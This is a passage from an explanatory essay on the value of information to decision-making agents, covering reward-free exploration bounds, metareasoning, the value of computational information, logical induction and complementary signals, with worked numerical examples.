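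The condition also requires agents to make very fine distinctions. If some possible replacement cost lies between 30 and 30.1, the workshop has to distinguish a fault probability of 0.300 from one of 0.301. Yet it would lose at most 0.1 on average by confusing them, and real agents tolerate losses of that size.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an imperfect agent must have learned. Their agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that an observer who knows only how the agent would act can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

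√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as getting a certain result at most k times in a series of tries or getting it more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly what probability the agent assigns to the result.

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.105 of the truth for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens 1% of the time, the error can be 0.021, about twice the probability, so a fairly competent agent may never have learned that the transition is possible. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent may need no model if all its goals concern the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that randomize or see only part of their environment, and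 shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

These later theorems show that the agent's choices carry the information in a model but, unlike Wentworth's, don't show that the agent stores that information separately.

### When the posterior is too large to store

A posterior over 30 yes-or-no facts can require more than a billion numbers, one for almost every combination of answers. An agent that can't store them all has to give some posteriors the same summary, and which ones should share a summary depends on which games are likely.

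Suppose the workshop's note has room for only one yes-or-no answer. It could record whether there were two alarms, which is all the workshop needs to know if replacement turns out to cost 40. If replacement costs 20, the workshop will leave the part in place after a single alarm, at an average cost of 30 instead of 20. A single alarm comes up 37.5% of the time, so the average loss is 3.75. The note could instead record whether there was any alarm, which is all the workshop needs to know if replacement costs 20. If it costs 40, the workshop will replace the part after a single alarm, paying 40 instead of an average of 30, and again lose 3.75 on average. The workshop should record whichever answer suits the more likely cost, so it now needs a forecast of the cost, which it didn't need with the three-valued note.

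Huang, Makur and colleagues (2019), in *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*, studied what to keep when the agent can say only that the later question will be random. A designer sees data X, which is related to another quantity Y, and may keep only a few features, meaning numbers calculated from X. Nature then picks at random the attribute that the designer must detect. The solution starts from a matrix that measures how strongly each value of X goes with each value of Y:

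B(x, y) = P(x, y) / √[P(x) P(y)]

A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits the relationship into separate patterns:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y) [1 + σ₁f₁(x)g₁(y) + σ₂f₂(x)g₂(y) + …]

Each f is a feature of X, each g is the matching feature of Y, and σ is the correlation between them. The designer should keep the features with the largest σ.

For example, suppose a weather station records every morning whether the pressure is high or low and whether the wind is strong or weak. The two readings are independent, and each goes either way half the time. The afternoon's pressure matches the morning's 90% of the time, and its wind matches 60% of the time. The values of σ are 0.8 for pressure, 0.2 for wind, and 0.16 for a feature that records the combination of the two. A station with room for one feature should keep the pressure. If the question is then about the afternoon wind,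 the pressure reading won't help, so treating the question as random is also a prediction that can be wrong.

Huang and colleagues reached the same features from several other starting points, including one in which the attributes are those easiest to detect. Much of their analysis assumes that the attributes are only weakly related to the data. They also tested the approach on images of handwritten digits, calculating features from how different blocks of an image vary together and using the digits' labels only to train a simple classifier on those features. Its error rate was 3.02%, about the same as the 3.05% of a small neural network trained to recognize the digits, though the task is fairly easy.

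### Exploring before the goal is known

An agent that can still gather data has to decide where to look. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the time. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, called an episode, and then starts again.

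Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split the work into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which says what each action in each state is worth, and must find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) without going back to the environment. Their method works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds policies that reach the state as often as possible.
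2. Pool all these policies, run ones drawn at random from the pool, and record what happens.
3. Estimate the probability of each transition from how often it occurred.
4. When a reward function arrives, calculate the best policy for the estimated environment.

The agent can't learn much about states it can hardly ever reach. It can safely ignore them, because no policy would visit them often enough to affect its total reward much.

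Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible reward. Jin and colleagues proved that order H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough for every possible reward function at once, even if an adversary picks the reward function after seeing the data. They also proved that no method can always succeed with fewer than order H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only order H²SA/ε², so not knowing the task multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S.

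The extra factor arises because the agent has to learn more about each action. With one known reward, it needs only a single number, the average value of the action's consequences. If any reward is possible, it needs the probability of each of the S states that might come next. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses a starting state from which every action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probabilities. A reward function can assign any reward to each end state. An agent that acts well under enough of these functions must have learned the probabilities, which takes order SA/ε² episodes. Combining about S such starting states in one environment gives S²A/ε².

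### A long list of tasks is much cheaper than no list

Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could explore in fewer episodes if it had to prepare for only a limited number of tasks. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can. Their agent gives itself a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, which it calculates from the number of tries alone, without any reward. For N tasks it needs on the order of log(N)H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

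The logarithm appears because the agent can use the same data for every task. The chance that it misjudges any one task falls exponentially as it collects more data. To keep the chance of any error the same across N tasks, the agent has to make the chance for each task N times smaller, which takes extra data in proportion to log N. Zhang and colleagues proved that this factor is unavoidable in their setting, where the agent must also estimate each task's reward function from samples.

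Later work has largely settled the remaining powers of H. These are the current results, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors, for environments whose probabilities may change between steps of an episode.

| What the agent must prepare for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One known task | SAH³/ε² |
| M known tasks | SAH³ log M/ε² |
| Any task | S²AH³/ε² |

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that the figure for any task is the lowest possible. A method that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 matches it. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the figure for M tasks and proves that the extra exploration must grow at least as fast as log M until log M reaches S. With more than about e^S tasks, the agent may as well prepare for every possible task.

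In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for any task takes roughly 1,000 times as much exploration as preparing for one, while preparing for a million listed tasks takes roughly 14 times as much. Even a very long and crude list of possible tasks therefore saves the agent most of the exploration. These guarantees cover every task on the list, however unlikely. An agent that also has probabilities for the tasks can explore even less by neglecting rare, low-stakes ones.

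Chen and Zhang's agent has the list while it explores. If the agent sees the rewards only after exploring, but they come from a fixed set of moderate size, the leading term is still about SAH³/ε². *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to reach it, but its method adds a term of order S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε, which is negligible only when ε is far below 1/(SAH)³. Ridel and Cohen reduced the added term to S²AH⁴/ε, which is negligible once ε is well below 1/(SH).

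All these results assume that the agent can list the states, but most real environments have far too many. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that describe each state and action by d numbers instead. If both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of those numbers, order d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough, however many states there are. If only the value of acting optimally is linear in them, the numbers may contain no information about where actions lead, and an agent that doesn't know its reward needs exponentially many episodes, even in an environment with no randomness. An agent that knows its reward needs only polynomially many in the same environment. Not knowing the task can therefore increase the number of episodes needed by far more than a factor of S. For more general ways of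 describing states, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) reported a large gap between the best methods and the known lower bounds.

### Choosing something smaller to learn

An agent that can't feasibly learn its whole environment can aim to learn part of it. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) designed an agent that picks its own learning target, a body of information too small to identify the environment but large enough to guide good decisions. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) gives the example of learning to play Go on a mobile phone. Learning the best policy might take so long that the designer would accept much weaker play in exchange for an easier problem.

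Suppose a town has 1,000 restaurants, and a visitor has no idea how they rank. Identifying the best one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. Settling for a random choice from the best 100 takes log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 100, or about 3.3 bits. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the visitor who settles needs about two-thirds less information and loses only about 0.05 in quality on average.

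Arumugam and Van Roy's agent looks for the target action that minimizes

(bits needed to identify the target) + β × (expected squared shortfall in reward)

The designer sets β, the weight on performance, and the agent recalculates its target as it learns. Bits here measure only how much the agent must learn, and the shortfall in reward measures how valuable that information is.

They tested the agent on problems with up to 250 actions, each with an unknown average reward. They compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. With a low β the agent acted almost at random, and with a high β it behaved like Thompson sampling. At some settings in between, it found the best action faster than Thompson sampling, apparently because an easier target can still lead to the best action.

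Finding the target also takes computation. At every step the agent drew 64 possible environments from its current beliefs and ran up to 100 rounds of calculation on them, which could cancel the savings if trying an action takes little effort. The agent also has to know what counts as a reward. If it doesn't yet know its task, it can use the average payoff across the tasks it expects, as when ranking signals, but the savings then depend on how much those tasks have in common. A visitor who may want either good food or a quiet table needs 3.3 bits for both if the same restaurants are best for each, and 6.6 bits if the two rankings are unrelated.

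## Why can a fact be worth buying when it changes no belief about the payoffs?

In the examples so far, a fact was valuable because the agent learned something from it about the payoffs of its actions. Other facts are worth buying because they make a problem easier to solve. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) illustrates this with a safe.

A safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and an agent that learns the number gains $1,000,000. The agent thinks every number is equally likely. The safe opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. How much should the agent pay for the first 20 digits?

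After the agent learns the digits, each possible value of the secret number still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, so a calculation that considers only those probabilities values the digits at zero. But knowing the digits cuts the number of combinations left to try from 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, to 2²⁰, about a million. At one attempt a second, a full search would take 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

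The naive calculation ignores the effort of searching. An agent that could try a trillion combinations effortlessly would open the safe anyway, so half the combination would be worth nothing to it. Halpern and Pass use the term "value of computational information" for what such a fact is worth to an agent that has to spend resources on computing. People often buy this kind of information. For example, companies pay to learn about processes that speed up production, and readers buy books on speed-reading.

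### Choosing a program instead of an action

In Halpern and Pass's framework, the agent chooses a program, and the program produces the action. The payoff depends on the state, the action and the cost of running the program, which may reflect its running time or its use of memory. Write u(M, x) for the payoff of program M in state x after costs, and f for what the fact might turn out to be:

Value of the fact = Σ_f P(f) max_M Σₓ P(x | f) u(M, x) − max_M Σₓ P(x) u(M, x)

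This is the standard formula with programs in place of actions. For the safe, a state includes the true combination, and a program is a list of combinations to try.

Mathematical questions require one more change. Suppose an agent has to say whether a large number is prime. It earns 10 for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and earns 1 for passing. Once it has seen the number, a very short program will give the right answer, either "print *prime*" or "print *not prime*", but the agent doesn't know which. The standard theory treats every mathematical truth as already known, so Halpern and Pass allow logically impossible states, such as one in which a prime number is not prime. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2018), Halpern, Pass and Seeman explain that a bounded agent may be wrong about what a program will output or how long it will run, and that only impossible states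 can represent such mistakes.

The agent can now put a value on learning that a certain program tests primes correctly and quickly. Suppose it has no test of its own and the number is below 2⁴⁰. A random number in that range has about a 3.7% chance of being prime, so the agent can always say "not prime" and earn about 9.3 on average. Learning this fact about the program is then worth about 0.7. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the agent does best without it by passing and earning 1, so learning it is worth 9.

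### The value of ten digits and of twenty

In one version of the safe example, Halpern and Pass set the prize at 10 and give the agent a deadline of 2²⁰ steps. A program that runs past the deadline incurs a penalty of 10. Suppose trying one combination takes one step.

1. With no digits, the agent can try 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ combinations. It succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so it expects about 0.00001. A longer search would cost as much as the prize.
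2. With the first 10 digits, 2³⁰ combinations remain. The chance of success is 2²⁰/2³⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the agent expects 0.0098.
3. With the first 20 digits, 2²⁰ combinations remain. The agent can try them all in time, so it is certain to win 10.

Ten digits are therefore worth just under 0.01 and twenty are worth just under 10, whatever the digits turn out to be. Each of the first twenty digits doubles the chance of success, so the second ten add about a thousand times as much as the first ten. A twenty-first digit would add nothing, because twenty are enough for the agent to finish in time.

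The answer changes if the agent has no deadline but pays 0.00001 for each attempt. With 19 digits, it would need about a million attempts on average, which would cost 10.5. It would do better not to start, so 19 digits are worth nothing. With 20 digits, the average cost falls to 5.2, and the digits are worth 4.8. A twenty-first digit would add another 2.6.

The value of the digits also depends on the other ways of opening the safe. If the agent could drill it open at a cost of 4, it would make 6 without any digits, so under the original deadline twenty digits would be worth 4 instead of 10.

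### A safe the agent may never meet

All these figures assume that the agent is already at the safe. If it has to decide earlier whether to learn the digits, it should multiply their value by their need probability, the chance that it will ever have a use for them. With need probability r, twenty digits are worth about 10r under the deadline. If learning and storing them costs 0.05, they are worth having when r is above 0.5%. Ten digits are not worth that cost even if the agent is certain to meet the safe.

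A small saving can be worth more than a large one if the agent can make it often. A trick that saves only 0.01 on a routine task is worth 20 to an agent that expects 2,000 such tasks, while half the combination of a safe the agent is certain to meet is worth 10.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

To use the formula, an agent needs probabilities for claims such as "this program will finish within 10,000 steps". Halpern and Pass acknowledge that working out these probabilities takes computation too. The agent's uncertainty about such claims is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows. Real agents always have some, because "you never know all the consequences of each belief" (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

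Leonard Savage noticed the difficulty in his own decision theory. In a 1967 passage that Icard (2014) discusses in *The Algorithmic Mind*, Savage considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory would require this person to calculate the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. If a right guess wins 10 and all ten digits seem equally likely, guessing is worth 1, so common sense suggests calculating the digit only if that costs less than 9. I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities".

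Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a way to assign such probabilities. It works like a stock market.

1. Each mathematical claim corresponds to a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price of the share.
2. Traders buy and sell at these prices. They include every trading strategy that a program can carry out in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
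3. Each day, the reasoner looks for prices at which the traders' combined strategy can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.
4. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one, which settles what some of the shares are worth.

No trader with a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits in this market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many good properties follow, including that the prices settle down over time and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. The reasoner often learns a pattern among mathematical claims long before it could prove them one by one. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10% that a particular one is a 7.

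A logical inductor could in principle supply the probabilities that Halpern and Pass assume, such as how often programs of a certain kind meet a deadline. But it does not estimate what any calculation is worth. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about", and that their guarantees hold only in the long run. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* also finds each day's prices by brute-force search through possible sets of prices, so it is too slow for an agent that wants to save computation to use directly.

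*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) extends this kind of approach to decisions. The agent faces a long series of problems, which may include bets on digits of π. It keeps testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and acts on those that correctly predict high rewards. This theory also concerns the long run, so it offers little help to an agent with a single safe to open.

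*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes Halpern and Pass for continuing to model the results of unfinished calculations with ordinary probability, and credits logical inductors with avoiding the mistake of treating a fixed result as a random event. The criticism matters most when calculations are related, because an agent that treats their results as independent will miss what one reveals about another. Halpern and Pass's framework lets the agent believe that results are related but has no rule for deciding which ones are.

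### When one calculation is informative about another

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2016) in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, tried to define how informative one calculation is about another. His definition uses a good predictor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the results of calculations, given a list of known results. Calculation X is more informative about calculation Z the more the predictor's probabilities for Z's possible results change when X's result is added to the list.

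Suppose X and Y are difficult, unrelated calculations that each give 0 or 1, and calculation Z gives 1 if exactly one of them gives 1. If X and Y were fair coin tosses, learning X alone would leave Z equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited computing time that learns the result of X can spend all its time on Y, which might raise its probability for the true value of Z from 50% to 80%. If a correct prediction of Z paid 10, the result of X would then be worth 3. As with half the combination, the predictor gains because it has less left to work out.

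Benson-Tilsen wrote of the proposal, "I don't think this works as stated". One difficulty is that a predictor powerful enough to calculate Z will get no information about Z from other facts. Another is that a predictor needs more time to process a longer list of known results. With enough extra time, it could calculate Z, so its probabilities would improve even if nothing on the list was relevant.

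The first difficulty was serious for Benson-Tilsen, who hoped to use the measure to recognize when parts of two different models of the world serve the same function. Whether they do should not depend on how powerful the predictor is. This difficulty matters less for an agent valuing facts for its own use, since a fact that saves a slow agent a week of work may save a fast one almost nothing. The second difficulty affects both uses. To measure a fact's value, an agent would have to compare what it can do with and without the fact in the same total time, including the time it takes to look the fact up.

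### Which thought to think next

An agent can also produce useful facts for itself by thinking. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for the resources it uses. Using this value to choose what to think about is called metareasoning. James Matheson and Good each proposed it in 1968, and Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in the 1980s and 1990s.

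Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied an agent that can run simulations to estimate the payoffs of its actions. Each simulation has a fixed cost, and after each one the agent either runs another or stops and takes the action that looks best. They proved that the average number of simulations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one simulation. If perfect information is worth 12 and a simulation costs 1, that average is at most 12. In some problems the actual number has no fixed limit, because the results may keep cancelling out.

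A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last:

One-step value = expected payoff of the best action after the computation − expected payoff of the best action now − cost of the computation

Suppose the workshop from earlier can simulate the wear on its part. Each run costs 1 and is an independent check that, like the cheap gauge, is right three times in four. The other figures are as before, except that a replacement now costs 60, so the workshop should replace the part only if the probability of a fault is above 0.6. A single alarm would raise that probability from 0.3 to 0.56. One run therefore can't change the decision, so its one-step value is −1, and the workshop won't start if it judges the run by that value. But two alarms would raise the probability to 0.79. If the workshop ran a second simulation whenever the first gave an alarm, it would pay for 1.4 runs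 on average and reduce its other expected costs by 4.1, for a net gain of 2.7.

Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule may stop too soon but never continues when the best policy would stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states that the rule is optimal if each computation brings a smaller improvement than the last. In the workshop's case, the first run alone brings no improvement but the second does, so this condition does not hold.

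Hay and colleagues call a less short-sighted rule the blinkered policy. It allows for any number of computations about a single action. This would give the right answer to the workshop's problem, since only the cost of leaving the part in place is uncertain. In tests with 25 actions, the policy did significantly better than the one-step rule and the other methods they tried.

### Why an exact answer costs more than the problem itself

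In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied agents that must plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the agent either acts on its current plan or runs its planning program a little longer. They proved that finding the best times to think and to act is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem.

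Even so, an exact answer is impractical. To decide whether another step of planning is worthwhile, the agent needs to know what the planning program would do in that step and the one after it. The most direct way to find out is to run the program to the end, which solves the original problem before the agent has decided whether to work on it. The agent would also have to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning, then how much to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

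*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because an agent that works directly on the problem reaches the same solution with less computation. It adds that some metareasoning can be better than either extreme. Lin and colleagues used the one-step shortcut with a planning program that keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost of its plan. The agent could estimate the benefit of further planning, without doing it, by predicting how the bounds would move. The method worked best where choosing when to think could help most.

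Another solution is for a designer to do the metareasoning in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes looking for the program that will perform best on a given machine, instead of having the agent optimize each step of its thinking. The agent then needs only a rule that takes little computation. Icard simulated agents that estimate probabilities by drawing random samples, with a penalty for each sample. The best agents that always drew the same number of samples scored 67.4 on average over 100,000 runs. An agent that used a short table to choose the number based on the size of the penalty scored 68.5, even though consulting the table incurred the same penalty as one extra sample.

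Language-model agents also benefit from metareasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which work is worth doing. At the main budget settings, it outperformed its counterpart in every matched comparison across four benchmarks and three leading models.

### A search the agent has not yet designed

The agent with the safe knows that the combination has 40 digits and that it will try combinations one after another, so it can count how many attempts the first 20 digits save. In other cases, an agent may have to decide whether to learn a fact before it knows how it will try to solve the problem, so it can't count the attempts the fact would save.

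Halpern and Pass's formula doesn't solve this problem because it takes the "max" over programs after the fact is known, which assumes the agent finds the best program for every possible answer without effort. Someone who learns a theorem but never sees how to use it will gain less than the formula predicts. Halpern and Pass also describe a version in which the agent chooses one program in advance that takes the fact as input. This version can account for the effort of using the fact, but the agent still has to know which programs it could choose.

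In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a player wins 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant sends the player the product of two large primes and promises to reveal the number if the player can factor it. This help is worth 99 to a player with unlimited computing power, but nothing or close to it to a player for whom factoring takes too much computation. Such a player can tell in advance that the help is useless only because it knows it would have to factor the product.

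An agent that can't describe its future search can still set an upper limit on the value of any shortcut, as the workshop could for any test. No fact about the safe can be worth more than the whole prize, about 10, or more than 4 if the agent can drill the safe open for 4. This limit rules out facts that cost more than it, but can't show that a fact that costs less is worth buying.

The agent can estimate a computation's value from past experience, as Arrow's buyers of information do. Icard reports that AI researchers most often sort computations into types by easily detected features and learn the average value of each type from past cases. Russell and Wefald used this approach in a program that plays the board game Othello, and its search was thirteen times more efficient than the standard method. An agent can use this approach only for types of computation it has already tried.

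Valuing a result for later reuse is harder, as when a theorem prover has to decide which lemmas to keep. Hay and colleagues faced this problem with the board game Go. Go programs simulate many games before each move and can reuse some of the simulations on later moves. A simulation's value should therefore include its effect on later choices, but Hay and colleagues noted that this would take a "nontrivial extension" of the theory. They ignored reuse when estimating a simulation's value and instead set a fixed threshold that the estimate had to reach. When no further simulation reached it, the program moved and saved the rest of its budget for later positions. With a threshold found by trial and up to 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games on a small board against a version that used a standard search method. The threshold is an estimate of what computing time will be worth later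 in the game, and it is the same in every position, so it can't identify which simulations will be useful again.

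## How does a fact's worth depend on the other facts the agent will have?

The agent with the safe gained about a thousand times as much from the second ten digits of the combination as from the first ten, because it already had the other half. The worth of many facts depends on what else the agent knows. An agent that learns now for later use is therefore uncertain about both the decision it will have to make and the other facts it will have by then.

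### Facts that are worth more together

Suppose two hidden bits are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an agent earns 1 for correctly saying whether they are equal. With no information, it is right half the time. Learning only one of the bits doesn't help, because the other is still as likely to differ as to match, so each bit alone is worth 0. Learning both makes the agent always right, which raises its expected earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the two together are worth 0.5.

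Facts are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less. An agent that values facts one at a time will miss complements. Suppose two bits cost 0.1 each, and the first is worth 0 alone but makes the second worth 0.5. Buying both brings a net gain of 0.3, but the agent will not buy the first because it values that bit at 0.

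Valuing pairs as well as single facts would solve this case, but 1,000 facts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Even valuing all of those sets may not be enough. If the agent has to say whether the number of 1s among 20 hidden bits is odd or even, knowing any 19 of the bits is worth nothing, while knowing all 20 is worth 0.5.

Whether two facts are complements depends on the decision. An agent that earns 1 for correctly naming either of the two bits gains 0.5 from whichever it sees first and nothing from the other, so for this agent the same bits are substitutes. Readings from the workshop's cheap gauge, which is right three times in four, can also be complements or substitutes, depending on the replacement cost. The values below are for two replacement costs, with a fault probability of 0.3 and a breakdown cost of 100.

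| Cost of replacement | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.1 |

If replacing the part costs 40, the second reading adds less value than the first. If it costs 60, one alarm doesn't justify replacement but two do, so the readings are complements.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, call two signals complements if each is worth at least as much with the other as without it in every decision problem. Their test uses the Blackwell order to compare two arrangements. In the first, a fair coin decides whether the agent sees both signals or neither. In the second, the coin decides which one of the two the agent sees. The signals are complements exactly when the first arrangement ranks at least as high as the second, and substitutes exactly when the reverse holds. Two copies of the same report are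 always substitutes. The two gauge readings are neither, because whether they act as complements or substitutes depends on the replacement cost.

### Why a little information may be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a similar pattern within a single signal. They gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, meaning its value is negligible relative to its amount.

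Suppose the workshop can buy a test of any accuracy, where accuracy is the chance of a correct reading for faulty and sound parts alike. At 50%, the test is no better than a coin toss. Up to about 61%, the probability of a fault stays below 0.4 even after an alarm, so the workshop leaves the part in place and the test is worth nothing. Each percentage point above 61% adds 0.46 to the test's value, and a perfect test is worth 18. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that this is typical of agents with only a few sensible actions, because weak evidence usually doesn't change their decision.

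The result also covers agents that adjust their action to every change of belief. For the agent with the squared-error penalty and a prior of 0.5, raising the accuracy from 50% to 51% adds 0.0001, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds about 0.01. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that free information never has a negative value, so if the first small amount has no marginal value and the information as a whole is useful, returns must increase somewhere in between.

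One exception is a workshop with a fault probability of exactly 0.4. It is indifferent between its actions, so any evidence can determine its choice, and each point of accuracy is worth 0.48 from the start. Another exception is information that comes as a small chance of a complete answer. An expert who has a 1% chance of knowing the part's condition, and says so when he doesn't know, is worth 1% of 18, or 0.18, to the original workshop.

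*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the signals alone, based on how quickly they become informative as their amount rises from zero. If that rate is zero, the first small amount has no marginal value for any agent, but if it is positive, that amount has marginal value for some agent. Whether returns to information increase also depends on how its amount is measured. Whitmeyer shows that they never increase under one natural measure, and that under another, adversarial measure they almost always increase over some range.

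An agent that studies a little of many subjects may therefore gain nothing from any of them, but it would be wrong to conclude that none was worth studying.

### When it is safe to pick the best next fact

A greedy agent always picks the fact that adds most to what it already has. This avoids comparing whole sets of facts, but it works badly with complements. Suppose an agent can learn two facts, choosing from the two hidden bits and several trivial facts worth 0.01 each. A greedy agent picks two trivial facts and gains 0.02, instead of the 0.5 it would gain by learning both bits.

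Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, call a problem adaptively submodular if the expected gain from an observation never rises as the agent sees more results. If the expected gain is also never negative, a greedy agent can expect at least 63% of what the best possible policy would achieve with the same number of observations.

1. Suppose the agent may make k observations. At any stage, the gap is the difference between what the best policy would achieve from the outset and what the agent has so far.
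2. If the agent now carried out the best policy in addition to what it had already done, it would close the whole gap on average.
3. That policy makes only k observations, and none of them gains value by coming later. So the best single observation available now must close at least 1/k of the gap.
4. After k greedy choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains. This is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

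For example, suppose an agent will face one of ten equally likely questions and has time to learn two facts. One fact answers questions 3 to 8, another answers 1 to 5, and a third answers 6 to 10. The greedy agent first learns the fact that answers six questions, and adding either of the others lets it answer eight. If it had learned the other two facts instead, it could have answered all ten.

Adaptive submodularity also saves computation. An observation's value cannot rise as the agent makes other observations, so an old estimate remains an upper limit. The agent can re-estimate the observation with the highest old estimate and, if the new estimate is still higher than the old estimates of all the others, choose that observation without re-estimating the rest.

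An agent can sometimes make greedy choice work by changing what it measures. Active learners, programs that choose which examples to have labelled, can score each label by the total probability of the hypotheses it rules out. Learning the first hidden bit rules out two of the four possible pairs, a gain of 0.5, and learning the second rules out one of the remaining two, a gain of 0.25, so a greedy agent will learn both. But it would value a third bit that didn't affect the payoff just as highly, if its hypotheses included one.

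Deciding when to stop gathering information is a separate difficulty. The workshop facing a replacement cost of 60 should not stop just because one gauge reading is worthless. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, found a setting where stopping for that reason is right. A naval unit is tracking a submarine that moves at random among k sectors. It checks one sector a day, and on the last day it must name the submarine's position. If the probabilities of the submarine's positions do not change from day to day, and one more day of tracking adds nothing, then no number of further days will add anything. In an example with four sectors, the unit names the correct position 40% of the time without tracking, 48.9% after one day and 50.0% after two, and a third day adds nothing. With payoffs between 0 and 1, further tracking after n days can add at most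 (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

### One lead among many

Substitutes are easiest to see when any of several leads could solve the same problem. Suppose each lead works with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent earns R once, however many of them work. An agent with n leads gains from one more only if all n fail and the extra one succeeds. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, derive the value of the extra lead, ignoring the cost of testing and any delay:

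Value of one more lead = p(1 − p)ⁿR

With p = 0.01 and R = 1,000, a lead is worth 10 to an agent that has no others and about 0.5 to one that already has 300. The 300 leads together are worth 951. Simpson and Sedjo compare this to the paradox of diamonds and water. Water as a whole is indispensable, but an extra litre is cheap because there is so much of it.

An extra lead can be worth less when all the leads are better. With 300 others, it is worth 0.1 if each lead has a 0.0001 chance of working. Its value peaks at 1.2 when that chance is 1/301, and falls to practically nothing when the chance is 0.1, because one of the others will almost certainly work. So an agent can set an upper limit on the value of another lead even if it knows only how many leads it has and the size of the reward.

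### The dispute over untested species

In the 1990s some conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect wild habitats, because an untested plant might contain the next important medicine. The search for such products is called bioprospecting. Economists' estimates of what a company should pay differed by a factor of more than 400.

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, treated species as interchangeable leads. Their highest estimate was for western Ecuador, one of 18 "hotspots" with many plants found nowhere else. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, report the numbers behind that estimate.

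1. A species yields a given drug with probability 0.000012, and a success is worth $450 million, so testing one brings in $5,400 on average. The test costs $3,600, which leaves $1,800.
2. A company needs the extra species only if about 250,000 others have failed, which happens 5% of the time. That reduces its value to about $90.
3. Companies start 10.5 such searches a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, this makes the species worth about $9,400.
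4. Western Ecuador has 0.00875 of these species per hectare. Losing a little habitat removes proportionally fewer species than area, so Simpson and colleagues counted only a quarter of that density. The result is about $21 a hectare.

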